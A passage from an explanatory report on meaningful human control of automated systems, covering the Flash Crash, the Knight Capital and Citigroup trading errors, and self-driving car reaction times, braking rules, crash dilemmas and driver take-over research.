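In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of American retail financial advisers mainly blamed "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading". The regulators' staff put more weight on the large sale, and their figures support this. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were selling for longer than a few minutes sold over 80,000 contracts net, while similar buyers took only about 50,000. The algorithm accounted for about 35,000 of the sales, so the two sides would have been roughly in balance without it if everyone else had behaved the same way.

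However, the algorithm sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes after the pause, while prices were rising rapidly. A large, fast sale was therefore not enough to cause a crash by itself, but it did cause one when buyers were already scarce and other programs were selling too. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

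Kirilenko and colleagues examined the fast traders' part in the crash using records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the account behind each one. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold all day while holding very little, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. They then measured how these traders' holdings changed from second to second as the price moved, and tested whether this pattern differed during the crash.

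The high-frequency traders' pattern did not change during the crash, but that of slower market makers, who also buy and sell all day, did. On all four days, the 16 high-frequency accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. In slides for an earlier draft, also called *The Flash Crash*, the researchers wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash".

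This is good evidence that the programs did not malfunction or suddenly change strategy, but weaker evidence that they were harmless, because the same behaviour can have a different effect when buyers are scarce. Selling 2,000 contracts would have mattered little that morning, when there were more buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the fast traders' sales coincided with significant further price falls, but they make no claim about cause from the pattern of holdings and prices.

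Researchers also disagree about the large order. The data firm Nanex argued that the algorithm never sent orders that would trade immediately, and only waited for buyers to accept its price. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the algorithm's trades and found that half of its orders were market orders, which accept the best price available. They suggest that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that follows the same index may have broken down. Traders who normally bought the cheaper of the two and sold the more expensive one would then have stopped buying the futures.

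In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded futures from his parents' house in west London. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel before they traded. His program kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price came close, which made it look as if far more people wanted to sell than really did. He had used the program on 6 May 2010. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year's home detention in addition to the time he had already spent in jail.

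Sarao's conviction does not establish what caused the crash. He had used the same technique on many other days without a crash, and according to the authorities, he switched the program off about five minutes before the E-mini reached its low. His orders may have discouraged buyers earlier in the afternoon. But he is the only one of these participants who intended to mislead the market, so he is easier to hold responsible than somebody who chose a bad setting.

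### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs bought and sold shares nobody had asked for, and the firm lost over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back to 2003.

The program was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. While Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

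In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code replaced Power Peg and used the same on-off setting that had once activated it. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. On the eighth, an order for the new service would switch on Power Peg, which no longer stopped automatically.

| When | What went wrong | What could have caught it |
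|---|---|---|
| 2003 to 2005 | Knight kept Power Peg on its servers and moved its counter | Deleting the function, or testing it again |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician missed one server | A check by a second technician |
| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled" | Somebody reading one and asking what it meant |
| From 9:30 a.m. | Unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit | An automatic link between that limit and the router |
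| The next 45 minutes | Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading | A rule on when to disconnect it |

The emails gave Knight almost an hour and a half to act before the market opened, the best opportunity anyone had that day. But staff did not usually read messages of that kind, and because nobody had designed them as alerts, the recipients had no reason to think they were important.

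After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large holding growing in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm when the account passed it, and it gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy. The account also held shares from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new shares were coming from and did not know which machine to stop.

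Technology staff then tried to repair the router while it was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, since undoing a recent change is a natural response to a failure. This made things worse because orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses even without a correct diagnosis, but Knight had no procedure for when to do so.

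In 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, about 1,500 per second. Averaged over that time, the loss was about $10.2 million per minute, or $170,000 per second, but the final amount depended on the cost of selling the $3.5 billion of shares Knight had bought by mistake and covering the $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Knight's trading also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, the firm made more than half of all trades while the price moved by over 10%.

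Knight had automatic checks, but most of them applied before orders reached the router. One limited an order's price to within 9.5% of the market, but it did not apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The SEC suggests a simple control that Knight lacked, which was to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This would have shown within moments that the router was buying more than Knight's customers wanted, whatever the cause.

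This is a clear failure of tracking. The main reason to send an order was that a customer wanted shares, but the router kept sending orders after the customers had received their shares. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

Tracing was also weak. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certification that the market access rule requires, after eight senior employees signed similar statements. The certification said that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied, and the chief executive did not notice the difference. Even a correctly worded certificate would not have helped much, because Knight's reviews had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive knew he was answerable without knowing what for, and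 the technicians who could have found the old function did not know it was active.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) said this was the first case brought under the market access rule. At its average rate of loss, Knight lost $12 million about every 70 seconds, so the mistake cost the firm far more than the penalty did. The order sanctioned only Knight, not its chief executive or any other individual.

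### Citigroup's basket order, 2 May 2022

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives an unusually exact account of how a person at Citigroup's London trading business entered a mistaken order, saw warnings about it and confirmed it.

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The tool that traders often used to build such baskets was not working, so at 8:54 a.m. the trader entered the order directly into the order system. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for their value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion, over 7,600 times what the trader intended.

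The trader then checked the value on the screen. The system should have multiplied the 58 million units by the index price, but the price feed was unavailable, so it used minus one. The screen showed minus 58 million, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56, a pop-up window appeared with 711 warnings. Only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The window mixed hard blocks with "soft" ones, which a trader can override. One soft warning should have displayed the basket's total value, but because of the missing price it displayed only a message that the total could not be found. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click. A final window showed what remained of the order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

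The automatic controls stopped most of the basket, as the following table shows, but they also had serious gaps.

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hard limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares per order | Blocked 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Hard limit on the value of the whole basket | Did not exist in London, and would have blocked everything |
| Hard limit based on each share's usual daily volume | Did not apply to this type of order, and would have blocked everything |
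| Checks for missing data and closed markets | Blocked seven orders worth $7 billion |
| Four controls that suspend orders during trading | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, but the bank had not introduced it in London. One of the four suspension controls stopped trading in a share once its price had moved 15%. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and never reviewed it. A 5% threshold would have stopped more orders.

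The trader's choice of algorithm provided the most useful protection, although nobody had intended it as a safety measure. The algorithm divides each order into small pieces and sells them over the day. It started at 8:56:40 with $189 billion of orders, and had sold only $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1%, when the trader cancelled the rest nearly 14 minutes later. Even so, the sales coincided with a sharp fall in several countries' indices. An index of European shares outside Britain dropped just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes.

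Several other people could have stopped the order sooner. The team that normally watched for such problems had handed over to another desk at 8:48 because of staff leave. Within seconds of the start, that desk's monitoring tool displayed 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The desk passed none of them on. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, and calling colleagues and checking the news to find out why it was falling.

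A third team monitored trading independently, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Nobody replied, so it followed up four hours later.

The trader was the first to find the mistake. At 9:07, the trader opened a separate risk screen, expecting it to show about $1.075 billion of added exposure to rising prices. It showed $800 million in the opposite direction, and growing fast. The trader went back to the order system, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. The risk screen helped because its figure contradicted the trader's expectation, while the minus 58 million had seemed to confirm it.

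The human in the loop approved the order with the wrong information and no serious prompt to reconsider. When one click dismisses a window of 711 warnings, people learn to click without reading them. The FCA called the window poorly designed, and clicking through it is close to Horowitz and Scharre's example of a weapon operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on. A single line stating that the trader was about to sell $444 billion of shares would probably have been more effective than the 711 warnings.

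The order failed the tracking condition at the first step because the system acted on a typed number that no longer matched anyone's reason for trading. The hard blocks partly restored the link to human reasons, because they responded to the danger of an enormous order whatever the trader believed. The tracing condition seems better met here than at Knight, because managers were in a position to know about the gaps. The New York desk already had the missing limit, and the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's arm for supervising banks, describes repeated warnings about Citigroup's trading controls from 2018 onwards, both from the authority and from Citigroup's own auditors. Citigroup had fixed many of the problems by May 2022, but it tested its systems one at a time without testing an order's path through all of them.

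The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024). The fines totalled about £61.6 million, more than the $48 million Citigroup lost on the trade. Neither notice included a penalty for an individual. It would have been unfair to put most of the blame on the trader, who made an ordinary typing error and corrected it. There is a stronger case for asking which manager was responsible for the missing limit, and fining only the firm leaves that question unanswered in public.

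### Normal accidents and reliable firms

In *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, Min and Borch (2022) ask whether such failures are avoidable. They compare two older theories of accidents, drawing on documents, 189 interviews with people who work in the markets, and fieldwork at an algorithmic trading firm.

The first is the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, which he based on the 1979 near-meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems with two features. One is complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways that people did not plan and cannot immediately understand. The other is tight coupling, where the output of one part goes straight into the next, with little time or room for anyone to intervene. He thought added safety devices often made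 matters worse by adding complexity or making people overconfident.

Min and Borch conclude that automated markets have both features. The Flash Crash is a good example. The selling algorithm used the volume created by fast traders as an input, and its sales then gave those traders more to trade. Firms in the share market reacted to the result within minutes. Nobody had planned this loop, and the people involved did not understand it until later.

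Knight and Citigroup fit less well. Tight coupling explains how a missed server or a number in the wrong field became so expensive so quickly, but the original mistakes were simple and somebody could have prevented them, so it would be wrong to excuse these accidents as inevitable. The SEC thought a "simple double-check" of the servers could have prevented all of Knight's losses.

The second theory comes from research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work for years with few accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe found five habits in them:

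- they look for small failures and report them
- they resist simple explanations of what went wrong
- they pay close attention to daily operations
- they prepare to recover from surprises
- in an emergency, they let the people with the most expertise decide, whatever their rank.

Knight did badly on the first two. In October 2011, one of its desks accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, and ten months later one of them did.

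Min and Borch recommend these habits to trading firms, though they note that most of the organisations in the original research were public bodies with no competitors. High-frequency traders compete on speed, so the same habits will probably cost them more and need stronger support from regulators.

They conclude that good practice inside firms can make the whole market less stable. On 6 May 2010, for example, it was sensible for each firm to pause trading when prices made no sense, because a firm that carried on could have lost a great deal of money. But when many firms paused together, they left too few buyers for other people's sell orders, and prices made even less sense. Every firm could have met the tracking condition for its own program, since each program responded to a real danger to its owner, even though the market as a whole responded badly to almost everyone's reasons.

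The Flash Crash also suggests that a market-wide stop is needed to protect other traders when cautious firms withdraw. In the futures market, the exchange stopped trades for everyone, so no orders could execute while buyers were missing. In the share market, buyers withdrew firm by firm while sales continued, and shares sold for a penny. Min and Borch likewise conclude that better practice in firms has to be combined with measures for the whole market. Regulators could, for example, collect the price limits at which firms' programs pause and check how many would stop at the same moment.

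## How fast a self-driving car must decide

A self-driving car must decide quickly because it keeps moving while its software is deciding, whereas high-frequency traders need speed because their rivals are fast. At 50 km/h, the car travels 1.4 metres every tenth of a second, so if someone steps into the road, it covers a few metres before its brakes take effect.

### One braking decision

Suppose a pedestrian steps out ahead of a car on a street lined with parked vans. In a conventional self-driving system, the sensor data pass through a chain of separate programs.

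| Step | What the software does | What people decided beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Records camera images and measures distances by laser and radar | Which sensors to fit, and how often they record |
| Perception | Detects an object, classifies it as a pedestrian, and estimates its position and speed | How certain a detection must be before the car acts on it |
| Prediction | Estimates where the pedestrian could be over the next few seconds | How much unlikely behaviour to allow for |
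| Planning | Compares possible paths and speeds and selects one, in this case to brake | The costs of harm, delay and discomfort |
| Control | Turns the plan into brake pressure and a steering angle | How hard the car may brake |

Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, divide the reaction time of such a system into three parts:

reaction time = wait for the next sensor reading + computing time + time spent in queues.

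A camera that takes 30 images per second can delay the response by up to 33 milliseconds, and a laser scanner that turns ten times per second can delay it by up to 100. Data also queues when the programs run at different rates. In Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, the program that combines the sensor data runs only ten times per second to match the laser scanner, which delays the response to anything that only the cameras have detected. The software also processes all the objects in an image together, so a harmless car at the edge of the image can delay the response to a pedestrian.

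Apollo's computing chain took 74 milliseconds on average and 203 in the worst case. The delay grew with the number of vehicles nearby, so the software was slowest in heavy traffic, where a quick response mattered most. Liu and colleagues also delayed the commands in simulated scenes until the car crashed. At 20 km/h, with another vehicle braking 10 metres ahead, the car could tolerate a delay of 622 milliseconds. At 25 km/h, with an obstacle emerging from a hidden spot 3.9 metres ahead, it could tolerate only 160. Apollo's average was fast enough for both scenes, but its worst case was too slow for the second, so the average alone is a poor measure of safety.

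These figures leave out some delays. *Zhuyi* (2022), which estimates how quickly a car must process its images, adds time for the software to confirm an object across several images. This keeps the car from braking for every flicker in a single image, but waiting for two more images at ten per second would add 0.2 seconds. The brakes then need a moment to reach full force. A total of 0.2 seconds from the pedestrian's first step to hard braking would be very good.

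### From camera images straight to a path

Many newer systems are end-to-end, which means that one neural network, or several trained together, turns camera images directly into a path. The steps in the table no longer correspond to separate programs that engineers can test one by one. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model of this kind that also writes a short explanation before it produces the path. Its computing time breaks down as follows:

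| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Encode the camera images | 3 milliseconds |
| Process the images and other inputs together | 17 milliseconds |
| Write an explanation of about 40 word fragments | 70 milliseconds |
| Produce the path | 9 milliseconds |
| Total | 99 milliseconds |

With the explanation, the driving system takes about 99 milliseconds in total, just within the 100 that engineers typically allow. Without it, the system would take 29 milliseconds. Each word fragment adds about 1.75 milliseconds, so an explanation three times as long would raise the total to about 239.

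*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines the published version of the model. The model starts with a random sequence of 64 pairs of accelerations and steering curves, one pair for each tenth of a second, and refines the whole sequence ten times to produce a path for the next 6.4 seconds. When it proposes several paths, it normally writes a separate explanation for each. Letting all the paths share one explanation, along with more efficient code, cut the delay by up to 69% and hardly reduced the variety of paths. The small loss of variety suggests that differences in the explanations' wording had little influence on where the car went.

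Other models are much slower. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, timed public driving models on one type of graphics card. Conventional driving networks took 63 to 85 milliseconds. Models that combine vision with language, or that predict how the scene will develop, took 0.49 to 4.1 seconds. On a real test car, one model took 1.03 seconds to compute a path, and preparing and passing on the images brought the total time from camera to finished plan to 1.5 seconds. That model had the highest benchmark score of all the models tested, but it failed to complete a 143-metre route in any of five attempts.

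It is unclear how much delay a car can tolerate. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), simulated cars drove well with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, crashed much more often at 150, and crashed on at least 83% of routes at 200. Yet one of the models in Huang and colleagues' test car completed every trip while following plans that were typically 2.3 seconds old.

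The test car was moving at no more than 14 km/h, which explains part of the difference. The rest probably comes from what the car does while it waits. A car that repeats its last command, such as "steer slightly left", soon leaves its lane, whereas one that has a path for the next few seconds can keep measuring its position and correcting its steering to stay on that path. *Beyond Planning* (2026) uses a similar idea, with a program that updates the steering and braking between camera images in under half a millisecond. But an old plan cannot include a pedestrian who stepped out after the car took the image it was based on. At 50 km/h, a car would travel almost 32 metres in 2.3 seconds.

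### Stopping distance

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is its speed in metres per second, t is the reaction time, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car travels before it starts to brake. The second is the distance it travels while braking, which grows with the square of the speed.

A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second. If it decelerates at 7 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for hard braking on a dry road, it needs 13.8 metres to stop once the brakes are applied. A reaction time of 0.2 seconds adds 2.8 metres, and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, typical of a surprised but attentive driver, adds 20.8 metres.

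| Speed | Reaction time | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 0.2 seconds | 2.8 m | 13.8 m | 16.6 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 seconds | 20.8 m | 13.8 m | 34.6 m |
| 30 km/h | 0.2 seconds | 1.7 m | 5.0 m | 6.6 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.5 seconds | 12.5 m | 5.0 m | 17.5 m |

If the pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the car with the faster reaction stops more than 8 metres short of them. The car with the slower reaction starts braking only about 4 metres away and hits the pedestrian at about 42 km/h.

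Driving speed matters as much as reaction time. A human driver at 30 km/h stops in 17.5 metres, only slightly farther than the machine needs at 50 km/h. If the pedestrian steps out only 15 metres ahead, a machine driving at 50 km/h still hits them at about 17 km/h, but at 30 km/h it stops with 8 metres to spare. Slowing from 50 to 45 km/h shortens the machine's stopping distance by 2.9 metres, twice as much as cutting its reaction time from 0.2 to 0.1 seconds.

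Rain also lengthens the stopping distance. If the road is wet enough to reduce the deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the automated car needs 27 metres to stop from 50 km/h and hits the pedestrian who was 25 metres away. A last-second decision to brake cannot prevent that collision, so someone must have decided beforehand that the car should drive more slowly in the rain or near parked vans.

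### Automatic emergency braking

Most new cars already have automatic emergency braking, which can brake when the driver no longer has time to. It uses cameras, radar or both to measure the distance to an obstacle and how fast the gap is closing. If a crash is near, it usually warns the driver, then brakes if the driver does not. Suppose a car is travelling at 36 km/h (10 metres per second) towards a stationary vehicle 15 metres away. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would reach the other vehicle just as they touched the brake. A system that reacts in 0.2 seconds would stop the car in about 9 metres.

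The largest study of the effect of automatic emergency braking comes from a partnership of car manufacturers and the American government, run by the non-profit research organisation MITRE. *Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (MITRE, 2025) combined equipment data for 98 million vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes. It found that cars with emergency braking had 49% fewer crashes into the back of another vehicle. The reduction was 46% in earlier models and up to 52% in newer ones (MITRE, 2025; CollisionWeek, *Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, 2025).

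MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* reports a much smaller reduction, 9%, in crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. People on foot are smaller than cars, often cross from the side and may be hard to see at night, so the system has less time to detect them. The study compared cars on the road without assigning the equipment at random, but a difference of about half in rear-end crashes is too large to dismiss as a difference between drivers.

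In the United States, manufacturers have installed these systems mostly by voluntary agreement. In 2016, 20 of them promised to fit emergency braking to at least 95% of their new cars, vans and pickups. They reached the last target this year, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. The standard was low, since a system could qualify by slowing a car by 8 km/h in each of two tests, at about 19 and 40 km/h.

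A much stricter federal rule from 2024 requires cars to avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 100 km/h and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Manufacturers had until September 2029 to comply, but on 24 November 2026 the road safety regulator proposed to give most of them until September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA justifies the delay by saying that current systems still have trouble at high speed and in poor light. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

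United Nations Regulation No. 152 sets the standard for automatic emergency braking in cars and vans in the countries that apply it, including Japan and European Union members but not the United States. It covers speeds of up to 60 km/h and requires a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared. The EU has required emergency braking on all new cars since July 2024, and systems that also detect pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026.

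People still have to choose when the system should brake. Setting it to brake earlier prevents more collisions, but it also makes the car brake more often for a shadow or a harmless parked car, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash. NHTSA has asked for data on this problem.

### What people decide before the journey

The designers of a fully self-driving car make similar choices for the whole journey, starting with the operational design domain, which can exclude snow, fast roads or any street the company has not mapped. They also have to match the domain to the sensors. The factory camera in the test car of Huang and colleagues had a field of view of only 25 degrees, too narrow for any of the models that used cameras. More training could not have made up for what the camera missed, so the researchers fitted wider cameras. When they later blacked out the side views of a model that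 had completed every trip, the car left its lane on both attempts.

Following distance depends on assumptions about other drivers. Responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars, defines a minimum gap around the vehicle. In a simplified version for two cars at the same speed, the gap behind the front car must be at least

v·t + v²/(2a₁) − v²/(2a₂),

where a₁ is how hard the rear car can brake and a₂ is how hard the front car might. At 100 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and both cars braking at 6 metres per second squared, the minimum gap is under 6 metres. If the front car might brake at 8, it is about 22 metres. The engineers' assumption about a stranger's brakes therefore makes a difference of 16 metres.

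Regulators make some of these choices. United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers systems that drive a car in its lane, requires a following gap of 1.5 seconds at 50 km/h, or about 21 metres. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. This is the stopping distance divided by v, assuming a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. For a difference of 36 km/h, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds. In effect, the regulators decided how quickly the car must react and brake, and which crashes they would accept as unavoidable.

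The planner, the program that selects a path, needs a way to compare harm with other costs. A very simple one could calculate

cost = H·p + D·s,

where H is the cost of a collision, p is its probability, D is the cost of one second of delay, and s is the number of seconds lost. Suppose the car is about to pass 60 metres of parked vans. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h takes 2.9 seconds longer and removes a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a child. The planner will slow down only if H is more than 2.9 million times D. In other words, if the designers treat hitting a child as no worse than a month of delay, the car will not slow down. They may never have thought about the number in those terms, but their settings imply an answer.

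End-to-end systems often have no such formula in the car. Instead, their designers choose the rewards used in training. In one experiment with a small version of *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA first rewarded good explanations alone. The explanations improved, but the car's movements matched them less closely. Adding a reward for consistency corrected this, and a further reward for safety reduced close encounters with other road users from 6.2% to 3.7% of cases. The designers still set the values, but they have to infer the relative weight of harm and delay from how the car drives, because they cannot read it from the finished network.

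Caution also creates risks. In *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) discuss the worry that pedestrians may learn to step out in front of automated cars, knowing the cars will stop. Drivers stuck behind a slow car may also overtake dangerously. These risks are reasons to choose the cautious speed carefully, for example by using it only beside parked vans, but they do not justify driving too fast to stop in time.

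### Crash dilemmas

Public debate about the values in self-driving cars has concentrated on a different kind of decision, adapted from the trolley problem. In that problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the version for cars, the brakes have failed, and the car must continue into one group of people or swerve into another.

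The Moral Machine, an online survey whose results Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, collected almost 40 million such choices from people in 233 countries and territories. Each time, the respondent saw two outcomes and chose who should die. The strongest preferences were to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The respondents were volunteers who had found the website, so they did not represent their countries' populations. Even a representative sample would show only what people prefer, which does not settle what a car ought to do.

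An ethics commission appointed by the German government had already rejected one of those preferences. Its 20 rules, published in 2017, put human life above animals and property but prohibit distinguishing between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and prohibit offsetting victims against one another. They allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries. Under the rules, people who create the risk, such as the car's passengers, must not sacrifice uninvolved bystanders. The commission thought true dilemmas depended too much on the situation for anyone to program an ethically unquestionable answer, and it wanted cars to drive so defensively that dilemmas hardly ever arose. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving includes the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics.

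The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that the trolley problem is a poor model for programming cars. The person beside the track knows who will die with each choice, while a car has only estimates. It might have a 3% chance of hitting a cyclist if it swerves and a 10% chance of damaging a parked van if it doesn't, and both figures could be wrong. The trolley problem also involves one person making an instant decision and sets aside legal and moral responsibility, whereas many people program a car over months and have to answer for the result. Johannes Himmelreich added in 2018 that everyday situations, such as approaching a crossing with a limited view, raise ethical questions that the extreme cases obscure.

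The physics supports this objection. A car that can identify two groups of people and calculate a path to either can usually brake, and braking reduces the harm to whoever is in front. Swerving hard uses some of the tyres' grip, which leaves less for braking. If the car has too little time for braking to help, it probably also has too little time to tell a healthy 30-year-old from a sick 60-year-old.

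But even small individual risks still raise a question about how harm is distributed. A car passing between a cyclist and a lorry, for example, can make its passenger safer by keeping a little further from the lorry, but this puts the cyclist in more danger. The difference is negligible on one journey, but a fleet may make the same manoeuvre 100 million times. If the chosen position moves a risk of one in ten million from the passenger to the cyclist each time, about ten cyclists will be hurt instead of ten passengers. The designers therefore choose which group bears the risk, although nobody ever chooses between known victims. The commission's rule about bystanders seems more useful here than in the rare dilemmas that made it famous.

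### Do values set in advance track human reasons?

Values set in advance can satisfy the tracking condition if the car changes its behaviour when the relevant reasons change. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) point out in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* that these reasons may be general, such as not injuring people, or specific, such as a passenger's wish for a smooth ride. A car that slows beside parked vans because a child might be there is responding to such a reason, even though its sensors cannot detect a child. Advance planning tracks this reason better than a very fast reaction could.

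Fixed values fail when the designers did not foresee what would matter. A human driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a collision can recognise an exception and later justify it to a judge. Mecacci and colleagues doubt that automated cars will soon have the moral sensitivity to assess such exceptions. They also warn against letting cars learn from human drivers which rules to ignore. If most people speed on a particular road and the car copies them, it tracks what drivers do rather than the reasons for the limit, and its designers have in effect changed a speed limit that elected authorities set.

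Engineers can test for this by adding a school sign, a parked van or a wet road and checking whether the car slows down. They have to run the test in a moving car or a realistic simulation, because recorded scenes can mislead. After Huang and colleagues trained one model further on local driving, its planned paths came closer to a human driver's in recordings not used in training. But on the road, the car drifted out of its lane on both trips, although it had completed every trip before the extra training.

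Designers can have the car slow down and stop in situations nobody thought to test, which gives people time to decide. This works well on a quiet street at 30 km/h. On a motorway, stopping in a lane can be more dangerous than continuing, and in many cars the designers rely on the person in the driver's seat to take over.

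## Drivers who are asked to take over

Driver assistance and Level 3 systems both use the person in the driver's seat as a fallback, but that person's role differs. Suppose a lorry has stopped ahead. If a car with driver assistance fails to detect it, the driver has to notice both the lorry and that the car is not slowing down. The driver of a Level 3 car may be reading email, so the car has to detect the lorry and brake by itself.

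### How long a take-over takes

Researchers usually measure take-over time from the car's take-over request, or from the moment a hazard appears, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 520 average times from 129 studies. They cite averages as different as 0.87 seconds, for participants who only had to brake at a red stop sign, and 19.8 seconds, for those who received a 60-second countdown. An earlier review of 25 studies, by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, found a mean of 2.96 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.96.

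Part of the variation comes from how much time the experimenters allowed. Eriksson and Stanton reported these averages for the most common time limits:

| Time available | Mean take-over time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 1.86 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 1.95 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 3.31 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 3.96 seconds |

Drivers who have more time take longer to act, so a long take-over time may only mean that the driver saw no need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues therefore want future research to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

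Drivers took longer to take over when they were holding a phone or other device, when their task required them to look at something, and when they had not yet experienced a take-over in the experiment. They were faster when the request came as a sound or vibration than when it was only visual or when there was no request. Age had no consistent effect.

A mean take-over time can hide dangerously slow responses. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer mean also had a wider spread. In a later presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) stressed that individual drivers could take much longer than the mean. If one driver in a hundred needs more than ten seconds, a million take-over requests will produce 10,000 late responses. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, where participants know that something is likely to happen. A driver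 two hours into a familiar motorway journey has less reason to expect it.

### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

A driver can grab the wheel before knowing what is in the next lane. Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter studied this in 2017 by showing 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting one to 20 seconds. After each scene, participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and judged their relative speeds. They placed the cars more accurately with longer viewing, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds.

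Steering also takes time to recover. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after resuming control to steer steadily again. A take-over time of three seconds therefore covers only the start of the recovery. Drivers may still be able to respond to some hazards during those 40 seconds, since braking for an obvious obstacle requires less understanding than changing lanes.

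### Ten seconds under UN Regulation No. 157

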